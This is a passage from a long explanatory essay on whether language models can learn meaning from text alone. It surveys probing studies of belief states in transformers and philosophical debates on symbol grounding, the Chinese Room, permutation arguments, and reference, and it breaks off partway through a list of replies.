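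The theorem applies quite directly to networks that read one token at a time and carry forward only a summary of what they have read. Its implications for transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are less clear because a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its context. Shai and colleagues therefore tested whether transformers represent belief states.

### Belief states inside transformers

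In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which a source moves at random between hidden states and produces a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Any belief about its current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

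The network received only the tokens and learned only to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues then used a linear regression as a probe to recover the three belief probabilities from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. The recovered points formed the same fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe was not simply producing a fractal from arbitrary data.

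Mess3 can't show whether a network keeps information beyond what it needs to predict the next token, because the next-token probabilities in Mess3 already determine the belief state. A second process that can show this produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. No two tokens in these sequences are correlated, so the rule can't be detected from pairwise co-occurrence statistics, only from the distribution over sequences of three or more tokens.

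An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give identical next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was 0.31. The information was spread over several layers, none of which contained the whole pattern. This is good evidence that training on the next token can teach a network distinctions that affect only later tokens.

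These artificial languages had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The ideal belief state for English would have far more dimensions than a network has room for, so a model would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet predict what information it would discard.

Among later papers, *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses Mess3 to study the effects of scale, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the theory to interacting agents. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov processes. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes, most of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. By then a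 linear probe could recover the belief states from the models' internal numbers, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

The probe results alone don't show that the models use this information, so Balcells and colleagues changed the models' internal numbers to match a different belief state. The models' predictions then shifted towards those that fit the new belief. Inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect. The shift might still come only from the part of a belief state that determines the next-token probabilities, and the paper leaves open whether the rest affects later predictions.

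### Shortcuts and imperfect predictors

The mathematics describes a perfect predictor, and no real model is perfect. A model's loss doesn't show which regularities it has failed to learn. A model within 0.001 bits per token of the best possible loss could still lack five abilities that would each reduce loss as much as identifying culprits. Falling loss is evidence that a model has learned more about text, but it might have learned to follow plots better or to remember more surnames.

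The argument also assumes that what a model learns will carry over to text it hasn't seen. Sutskever himself expressed doubts about this in *Ilya Sutskever*, a later interview with Patel, where he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

A model can also get much of the reduction in loss from shortcuts. Suppose that culprits in detective novels are rarely the most obvious suspect, and that a model using this convention can give the right name a probability of 1/2. Its loss falls from 2 bits to 1, so it gets about half the possible reduction without using the clues. Following the clues would then reduce the loss by only about one more bit per novel, or 0.0001 bits per token in the earlier example. The incentive to reason is therefore smaller, though still present, and it is strongest in novels where the clues contradict the convention. Testing a model on those novels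 would also show which method it uses.

Michael raises a similar problem for code. Programmers choose the values in their tests, and if their choices are biased, a model may be unable to separate the bias from the rules of the programming language. For example, if programmers rarely tested large numbers, a model could do well by memorizing the results for small ones, but it would then fail on large ones.

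Balcells and colleagues found that even good predictions in their experiment could have come from a shortcut. One model's typical accuracy was about what an ideal predictor could achieve from only the last three to five letters. The researchers needed the probes and interventions to find evidence of anything more than that.

### The same predictions by different means

Two systems that give identical probabilities have identical losses, however they work inside. A table listing every possible text with its next-word probabilities would predict perfectly without any inference. For real text, such a table would be impossibly large, which is why the argument includes a premise about limited size. That premise rules out the table, but inference isn't the only remaining possibility.

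Shai and colleagues mention that Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it perfectly solved the process with two random bits, yet its belief states were not linearly represented. So a transformer can predict perfectly without the geometry that the researchers found. That geometry is what ordinary training tends to produce, at least for these processes. To find out whether a language model has learned a logical rule, researchers have to look inside it or test it on cases where the rule and its likely substitutes give different answers.

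### What the text is about

Even if a model has learned every distinction that helps to predict text, these may not match the distinctions in the world that the text describes. Causal states depend only on the probabilities of future tokens, so a perfect predictor of text does not need to distinguish two situations that would lead people to write exactly the same things.

Sutskever's example of a detective novel is a favourable case because the story itself determines who the culprit is. In a newspaper report of a real trial, the best prediction after "the jury found the defendant" depends on what the jury decided, and juries are sometimes wrong. What the defendant actually did affects the next word only through its effect on the evidence, the verdict or some other part of the record.

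Michael argues more generally that a model may have learned what encyclopedias commonly report, what most people believe, what American schools teach or what appears in the news. All of these correlate strongly with the truth and with one another, but they sometimes differ. He sees no reason to think that a model singles out the truth, except where the truth helps to predict what people write.

Matching a model's internal states to things in the world is also a problem. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, and even within one model, an observer could swap the names of the hidden states without changing any prediction. Michael replies that matching the states may be easier than learning the structure. Someone who has learned the whole structure from observations only has to find out which state is which, and that may take far less information. He admits that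 his example assumes the learner already knows that the source is a hidden Markov model.

The prediction argument is more convincing for some levels of meaning than for others. If *dog* entails *animal*, that relation holds whatever labels are used for the two, and learning it can help a model predict text wherever it affects what people write. Estimating a writer's intentions can also help with prediction, though estimating intentions is different from having them. Reference is the hardest case because it depends on which thing each label belongs to, and a model can predict the text equally well without determining that.

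## Can symbols defined only by other symbols have meaning?

Philosophers and psychologists raised the problem of matching words to things long before today's language models, when most artificial intelligence programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. The best-known versions are John Searle's Chinese Room and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. They reach different conclusions, though people often treat them as a single objection.

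### The Chinese Room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a claim by some researchers that programs that answered questions about simple stories literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English. He identifies the characters only by their shapes, and the rules tell him which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. The people outside call the incoming pages stories and questions, and call his responses answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer running the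 same program has nothing more than he has.

Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough by itself for understanding. He still accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine. He also allows that something made of other materials might understand if it had the same causal powers as the brain.

A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle is assuming that nothing inside the man can understand Chinese unless the man does. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that Searle also can't assume that manipulating symbols is insufficient for meaning, because that is an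 empirical question.

Searle's argument is not evidence that text lacks semantic structure, even if he is right that producing perfect answers doesn't amount to understanding. The rules in the room must reflect a great deal about how Chinese words relate to one another, or the answers about the hamburger would be wrong.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how someone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Each unknown word leads to a definition made of more unknown words. He thinks this would be difficult but not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, and he attributes their success to their knowledge of a first language and of the world. He thinks learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible.

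The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, not only for the people who interpret its output. Harnad concludes that some symbols have to be connected to an ability to recognise things through the senses. Other symbols can then inherit this grounding. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could in principle identify a zebra on first seeing one.

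Harnad thinks the solution to the problem involves the senses. Searle disagrees. He says that if the room were inside a robot and some of the incoming symbols came from its camera, the man would just have more symbols to process. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's argument also applies to neural networks, whereas Harnad's was aimed only at symbolic programs. Harnad even proposed neural networks as a way to learn the sensory features of categories such as *horse*. But he has since applied his objection to language models too, because a network trained only on text receives no sensory input.

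### How many words need grounding

If words can inherit grounding through definitions, only some of them need a direct connection to the world. Harnad and several colleagues set out to count them. Suppose a tiny dictionary has three entries:

- *hot*: not cold
- *cold*: not hot
- *lukewarm*: neither hot nor cold

A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the entries. But a reader who has learned *hot* from experience can work out *cold*, and then *lukewarm*. Starting from *cold* also works, but starting from *lukewarm* doesn't, because *hot* and *cold* still define each other.

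A grounding set is a set of words from which a reader can learn all the others by looking up their definitions in the right order. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. If a reader knows no word in some circle, they can't learn any of its words, because each definition uses another unknown word in the circle. If the reader knows a word in every circle, the unknown words form no circles among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition containing only known words. The reader can learn that word and repeat the process until they know them all.

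Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, looked for the smallest grounding sets in four English dictionaries. They first removed words that define no other word, and repeated this until there were none left to remove. They called what remained the kernel, and then searched it for the smallest sufficient set:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
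|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5% of the words or fewer were enough to define the rest. The sets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum, because finding the exact minimum is computationally very hard. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also simplified the dictionaries by using only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech and ignoring grammar, word order and function words such as *not* and *if*. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) identifies the restriction to first definitions and the amount of computation required as limits of this work.

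These results help both sides. A few hundred or a thousand grounded words could be enough to define all the others in a dictionary, which is encouraging for someone who thinks text contains most of what there is to know about meaning. But the number of grounded words can never be zero if the dictionary defines every word it uses. If you start with any word, move to a word in its definition, and keep going, you must eventually return to a word you have already passed through, because the dictionary is finite. So there is always at least one circle of definitions.

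The small size of these grounding sets also doesn't mean that a child could learn a whole set by pointing at things. More than half of each smallest set comes from the kernel's largest part, whose words are on average more frequent and learned earlier than other words, but not especially concrete. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad stresses that a dictionary has many smallest grounding sets and that any one of them is enough. For instance, a learner doesn't have to ground *animal* directly if it can be learned through definitions from other grounded words. A learner could also start with a larger set of easier words.

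A corpus contains much more information than a dictionary's definitions, so a learner might need even fewer grounded words than these counts suggest. Whether the number could fall to zero depends on how tightly the relations among words restrict what those words can refer to.

### One text with many interpretations

The entries for *hot* and *cold* would still be correct if the two words exchanged meanings. Adding more text, such as a statement that ice is cold, would not rule this out, because *ice* and *fire* could also exchange meanings, as could other words throughout the vocabulary.

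In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this difficulty against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He relied on the theorem that, for any structure and any collection with the right number of members, there are relations among those members that have that structure.

To see why, suppose the original structure consists of a relation R among some objects. Pair each object x with a member f(x) of the new collection, in any way that uses each member once. Then define a new relation R′:

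f(x) R′ f(y) if and only if x R y

The new relation has exactly the same structure as the old one. So if someone claims only that the world contains some relations with a certain structure, the claim is true whenever the world has enough things in it. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, we could then discover nothing about the world by observation except how many things there are.

In 1980, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used results from mathematical logic to make a related argument about language. He argued that even an ideal theory that fits every possible observation has interpretations its users don't intend. The following year, he published a version that uses permutation, or exchanging the things that words refer to.

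Consider three words, *whale*, *dog* and *ant*, in a text that says which kinds of animal outweigh which. The permuted interpretation below moves each word to a different animal and adjusts *outweighs* to compensate:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| *whale* | whales | dogs |
| *dog* | dogs | ants |
| *ant* | ants | whales |
| *outweighs* | holds for whales and dogs, dogs and ants, whales and ants | holds for dogs and ants, ants and whales, dogs and whales |

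On the ordinary interpretation, "A whale outweighs an ant" is true because whales and ants are on the list for *outweighs*. On the permuted interpretation, the sentence is about dogs and whales, and it is true because that pair is on the new list. "An ant outweighs a dog" is false on both interpretations. Every sentence of this form has the same truth value on both interpretations.

In general, let I be an interpretation and π a permutation of the things in the world. Then:

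(I(a), I(b)) is in I(R) if and only if (π(I(a)), π(I(b))) is in π(I(R))

The left side is the condition for "a R b" to be true on the original interpretation, and the right side is the condition on the permuted one. Sentences built with *not*, *and*, *all* and *some* also keep their truth values. With three kinds of animal there are six such interpretations, and with ten there are more than 3.6 million.

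A definition of *outweighs* as "is heavier than" wouldn't help, because the permutation can adjust *heavier* in the same way. Putnam thought the same was true of theories of reference. Someone might propose that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, but *causes* is one more word to reinterpret. Critics replied that causation itself connects the word to the thing, whatever anyone writes about it. That is a good reply for someone who has seen a whale, but it doesn't show that a reader could work out the connection from the text alone.

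### Ruling out the strange interpretations

On the permuted interpretation, *outweighs* stands for an arbitrary list of pairs. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that a correct interpretation favours the natural ones. If *outweighs* has to stand for a relation of weight, only two of the six interpretations remain, one of which is the ordinary interpretation. In the other, *whale* refers to ants, *ant* refers to whales, and *outweighs* means "weighs less than", which is just as natural a relation.

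A richer text can rule out this reversed interpretation. If *together* also keeps a natural meaning, the sentence "Two dogs together outweigh either one" is true when *outweigh* means "weigh more than" and false when it means "weigh less than". So rich structure is much more effective at ruling out wrong interpretations when combined with naturalness than it is alone.

*Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* describes a similar way out, which is to take relations "in intension". This means treating "weighs more than" as a particular relation, not just as a list of pairs. The claim that things in the world stand in that relation is then substantive.

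The difficulty is saying which relations are natural. Newman had expected his opponents to fall back on a distinction between important and trivial relations, which he considered much harder to defend. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related point with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word *grue*, which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Many ordinary words might need equally awkward definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental to reality. A learner can prefer relations that are simple for it, but speakers may not have been using those relations.

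The same paper gives the example of *dragon*, whose vectors in English and Portuguese have almost identical positions relative to the words for *serpent* and *monster*. The two languages share this structure even though dragons don't exist, so agreement between two languages can't by itself show that a word refers to anything.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that text may nevertheless be enough to learn what words refer to, because people everywhere use language to talk about much the same world. He imagines a radio that listens to talk shows and has a camera with a single pixel. From the conversations alone, it learns that *violet* and *purple* occur in very similar contexts, while the contexts of *yellow* and *turquoise* differ more. Eventually its arrangement of colour words has nearly the same shape as human colour perception. The radio can then match this arrangement to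 the colours from its camera without anyone telling it which word goes with which colour.

This avoids Newman's theorem because the words and the colours each have their own relations before they are matched. The camera and its processing fix the distances among colours, so nobody can redefine those distances to suit the words. If the two arrangements have exactly the same shape, the number of perfect matches equals the number of symmetries of that shape. Four colour words spaced evenly around a circle can match four evenly spaced colours in eight ways, by rotation and reflection, but in only one way if all four gaps are different.

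Søgaard's argument is a strong reply to the idea that a learner must see words and things paired together. But his radio has a camera as well as text, and it gets one of the two shapes from each. He finds a similar clue to meaning in the Chinese Room, where the man might notice that a certain phrase arrives only in the morning. That clue depends on the man's sense of time, which isn't in the symbols either.

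Real word spaces and perceptual spaces also match only approximately, so a nearly symmetrical arrangement can produce the wrong match even if an exact match would be unique. Søgaard's own experiment with images used some known image-word pairs to find the match.

### Meaning as a place in a system of concepts

Another reply is that reference matters less to meaning than the objection assumes. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend conceptual-role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning consists largely of its relations to other concepts. They begin with terms that have no obvious referent, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". People can also reason about an "aphid-sized accordion", although none exists.

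Their best example is *postage stamp*, which does have ordinary physical referents. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. People would recognise these as stamps without having considered them all in advance, because someone pays for them so that a letter will be delivered. The concept depends on *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*, and it changes when they do. When credit cards became a form of payment, people understood that they could use them to buy stamps.

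Piantadosi and Hill in effect treat these roles as latent variables that a model can infer from text, much as someone could infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also mention mathematical results on reconstructing the shape of a system with many dimensions from a series of measurements along just one. These results show that a record can contain much more information than it seems to, but they don't establish that text meets the conditions for such a reconstruction.

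Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. This seems right for *justice*, but it also implies that reference can matter for *coconut*. A system that has the word's whole verbal role but can't pick out a coconut still lacks part of what most people know.

A symbol's role can also fit more than one interpretation, even in logic. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a symbol such as AND means conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. But if someone reads TRUE as false and FALSE as true, the table for AND describes *or*, since its result is false only when both inputs are false. More context can help decide between the two readings, because people usually assert what they believe, and so use true sentences differently from false ones.

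In linguistics, the idea that meaning is relational goes back to Ferdinand de Saussure's structuralism in the early twentieth century. Mickus (2024) explains in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* that Saussure grouped words into associative series by shared form (*teaching* and *teacher*), similar meaning (*teaching* and *education*), or accidental resemblance (*teach* and *peach*). The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev developed the narrower notion of a paradigm, a set of words that compete for the same position, such as Sahlgren's *hungry* and *thirsty*.

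Mickus argues that language models are models of such paradigms, with membership a matter of degree. Given "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", a good model should put most of its probability on the days of the week. Other sentences can reveal the order of the days and which ones are part of the weekend. But a reader who has only the texts couldn't use all this structure to tell which day it is today.

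*Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) objects that people don't treat language as a closed system. Someone who knows the word *recession* can connect it with *money* and *finance*, but can also recognise a particular recession in a chart of stock prices. This suggests that human concepts combine verbal and nonverbal information, so the relations between words supply at most part of what words mean to people. Researchers in language processing are divided about whether that part counts as understanding. In a 2022 survey reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

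### Circumventing the problem or cheating

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded. They diagram the routes from a question to an answer. A person can consult and interpret texts, and also has direct experience of the world. A language model turns a prompt into output, which a person then interprets, and this route has no arrow for experience.

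They call the model's answer sound if every proposition in it belongs to the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the asker's situation. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is a sound answer even though it omits water, but adding soil would make it unsound. By this standard, a model can be right about many things without any grounding of its own.

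Floridi and colleagues reply to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles are themselves grounded in bodily experience and in social practices, such as giving reasons and taking responsibility for claims. Two systems could therefore have similar patterns of relations without the same kind of meaning. This is a fair objection to equating a model's concepts with a person's, but not to the claim that the model has learned the relations. Floridi and colleagues accept that text reflects taxonomic and inferential connections.

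The mathematics doesn't prove their conclusion about grounding, because they leave the experience arrow out of the model's route from the start. They also deny that images or a robot's sensors would supply this arrow, because they hold that such systems process representations of the world and don't experience it. But human vision also depends on signals from the eye, so they still need to explain what makes human contact with the world direct.

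Harnad responded in December 2025 with *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, in which he agrees that language models have no grounding. He distinguishes direct grounding, which people acquire by trial and error with things, from indirect grounding, which they acquire from descriptions in words they have already grounded. He thinks language models can't do even the indirect kind, because they have no directly grounded words to build on. He describes their success in conversation as cheating, because they exploit an enormous stock of text from people whose words are grounded.

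Harnad also finds the experience arrow too weak. He thinks grounding requires the ability to act on things and learn from the consequences, as well as to receive input from them. A robot with the full range of human verbal and physical abilities would meet his standard, but Floridi and colleagues would also require it to have experience. Searle's standard would be whether the robot's physical workings had the causal powers of a brain.

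Harnad adds that a source of definitions doesn't need grounding to be useful. Someone who already knows what *horse* and *stripes* mean can learn *zebra* from a dictionary, even though the dictionary understands nothing, and can learn it from a language model in the same way. This is hard to explain unless the model's output preserves the relevant relations among words.

### Which levels of meaning the objections reach

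The permutation argument leaves similarity, relations among words and entailment intact. If *dog* and *wolf* have similar distributions, swapping their referents doesn't change those distributions. The entailment from "John drives a car" to "John drives a vehicle" also survives, as long as the same permutation applies in every situation.

The objections are strongest on reference. Structure alone can't determine what words refer to, and the replies that work best add something to the text, such as a preference for natural relations, a camera or a small set of grounded words. The dictionary studies suggest that the addition could be small, but not that it could be left out.

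The Chinese Room also concerns intention, because Searle denies that a program could mean anything by the symbols it produces. The man in the room could follow rules for telling a polite request from a complaint, and return a suitable answer to each, without intending to say anything.

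## Can words refer without perception or intention?

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Intention is central to their argument, which is aimed at language models. The best-known part of the paper is a story about an octopus.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller imagine two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière note that Bender and Koller stress the octopus's lack of communicative intent, since it sends signals that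 fit the pattern without wanting to tell anyone anything. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked about objects it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to convey. "It's cold in here" belongs to at least two pairs, since it can be a request or a report. They define understanding as retrieving i given e (quoted in *The Singleton Fallacy*), but a corpus contains only the expressions, not the intents.

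The octopus thought experiment supports two claims to different degrees. The conceptual claim is that form, the string of marks or sounds, is different from meaning. The learning claim is that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

Few people would dispute the conceptual claim, which the story illustrates well. An octopus that needs nothing could send exactly the same signals as a castaway who needs help, so there must be more to what the castaway means than the signals.

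The story isn't enough to support the learning claim. Speakers' intents are missing from the corpus, but so is every other latent variable, and Julian Michael replied that statistical models routinely infer latent variables. How much of a speaker's intended meaning a learner can recover is partly a question for mathematical proof. The story relies only on intuition about what a superintelligent animal could work out, and it's hard to see why such intuitions would be reliable.

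The prediction about the catapult is easier to check. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to this sort of question. This is an imperfect test of the octopus, which has read only two people's telegrams, while a language model has probably read many descriptions of coconuts and catapults. Still, the answers show that a large corpus can make up for a lot of missing experience, though not that the model could tell which things on the beach are the coconuts.

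### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's words refer to anything, which is a separate question from whether the model has learned what they refer to. They begin with two copies of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants at a picnic happen to trace one in the sand, and a friend called Luke texts the other. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

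Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano but true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel. But it is a false statement about Peano, so something other than Luke's beliefs must connect the name to Peano.

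Mandelkern and Linzen base their answer on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, people give something a name and others pick the name up from them, so a chain of use connects Luke's use of "Peano" to Peano himself. Hilary Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts to settle what their words refer to. Many people can't tell elms from beeches, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is still false.

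Putnam also imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the two populations could have written exactly the same things about "water". But the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, because those were the liquids people used it for.

This develops the causal reply to Putnam's own permutation argument. The strings that a language model trains on have histories of use that lead back to Peano, beeches and water. Those histories exist whether or not a reader could discover them from the text, so reference doesn't depend on what the speaker knows.

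According to Mandelkern and Linzen, whether a model's words inherit these histories depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. They don't claim to have a decisive argument that it does, but they think the usual reasons for doubt are weak. One possible requirement for membership is drawing ordinary inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". These inferences are connections between words, which a language model is best placed to learn.

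Reference might also require an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. Requiring Luke to intend to refer to whoever fitted his beliefs would be too strong, because he would then fail to refer to Peano. Young children seem to meet the weaker requirement, although they can't explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet it.

Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen of text. If he learned to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would probably accept that his words referred to things, even though he had never perceived any of them. The example is a strong case against requiring perception for reference, but a weaker comparison with language models, because Izzy is a person and we readily assume that he wants to get out.

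Koch also uses a causal theory of reference based on Kripke's to argue that language models can use names and natural-kind terms with their usual reference.

### Do words refer, or do people?

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, respond to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, on which meaning depends mainly on the speaker's mind. They accept that it matters whether a model's words refer. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to be able to call the sentence false, which is difficult if its "Peano" refers to nobody.

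They object that the argument from history covers only a narrow class of words. It may work for *Peano* and *water*, but the history of *democracy* or *love* doesn't lead back to an object. Words such as *here* and *us* depend on the speaker's situation, and it isn't clear where a language model is when it writes *here*. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to names and many ordinary nouns.

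Another objection is that a tokeniser may split *motionlessness* into *motion* and *lessness*, and Baggio and Murphy doubt that such pieces have histories of use. This seems less serious, because the model's output still contains the whole word, and a child who reads a word one syllable at a time can refer to the same thing as an adult who reads it at a glance.

Their deeper disagreement is over what reference is. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that people, not words, refer to things. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data. The reader treats them differently because she assumes that Luke meant to tell her something. Mandelkern and Linzen would say that she is right to do so, since Luke's words have a history that the trail lacks.

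Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that becomes as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia, though it was trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences. They think this would obviously have no philosophical significance. But an externalist could agree that this model's words don't refer, because the ants weren't talking about anything. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks fluency is enough for reference.

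Baggio and Murphy end with a compromise for practical purposes. They suggest that an AI system's summary of physics papers can be about electrons even if the system doesn't refer to electrons. The summary is about electrons in the sense that it has the same subject matter as a person's summary, so readers could check it against the facts.

### Internal states that are about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in the model's internal states instead of in the history of its words. They ask what would make such a state, for example a vector, be about a dog or a city, regardless of how anyone interprets it. Drawing on theories that philosophers developed for animal brains, they propose two conditions.

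To represent a thing, a state must carry information about it, which it does when a causal connection makes the two occur together, as with smoke and fire. But information isn't enough, because a representation must be capable of being wrong, and smoke without fire isn't an error. So the state must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from a history of selection or learning. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they did so. When one fires and there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene because it has failed to perform its function.

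They argue that a language model's states can meet the condition on information because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world. This connection is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it because of what others have said and written.

For the condition on function, their clearest case is fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a chat model. In a common form, people rank the model's answers partly by truthfulness, and developers then train it to produce answers that people would rank highly. If an internal state persists because it helps the model give accurate answers, its function is to carry information about the facts. The model doesn't always have to be accurate, since a state with this function can still misrepresent them.

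It is somewhat unclear what the training selects for, because people can reward only what they believe to be true. A state might therefore have the function of tracking their beliefs instead of the facts. Even then, it would be about something other than patterns in text. A more important limit for the argument from text statistics is that the rankings add information the text didn't provide.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough for reference by itself. As in the prediction argument, a model may save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorising the many ways to describe it. In their later summary of the paper, they say this is most plausible in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps a model predict legal moves.

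Under the right conditions, a system can refer without images or a body, because it can get the information from text and the function from training. Images or a body would not be enough for reference either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect words richly with sights and movements. But it would still be learning from recordings of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model learns from their writing, and its states might represent only patterns in the recordings.

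A body makes no difference by itself either. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for the robot to carry out, but the model does not learn from whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new function. Newer systems do learn from successful action. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this can strengthen the connection, and that the imagined recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does.

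They distinguish this connection to things in the world, which they call referential grounding, from four other things called grounding, such as links between a word and sensory images or between one word and another. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to the problem, but maintains that it remains unsolved.

### The argument from missing intentions

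Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject reference of either kind for language models. Their argument is short:

1. A string has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have those intentions.
3. So the strings that language models produce have no literal meaning.

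They support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she is talking about one. On that reading her statement would be true, but most people would probably judge it false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat the word meant.

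Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words, because people could have adopted other conventions for any of them. *Boot* can mean part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada, so a speaker has to be using one set of conventions or the other. The required intentions can be implicit. When Sita's thought about the flying animal leads her to say *bat*, that connection is her intention, and she doesn't have to think about conventions.

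For the second premise, they argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. A model processes numbers that stand for tokens, and the same type of network can learn to process proteins or brain scans. They doubt that anything inside the model encodes that its input is language. They add that *bat* has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

That last point is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers adjust each token's vector to its context, so the internal states for *bat* can differ between a text about caves and a text about baseball. The example therefore gives little support to the second premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more convincingly that any set of vectors allows many interpretations. This is the permutation problem again, and it counts against reference more than against a model's ability to distinguish the two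 uses of *bat*.

They consider several replies:

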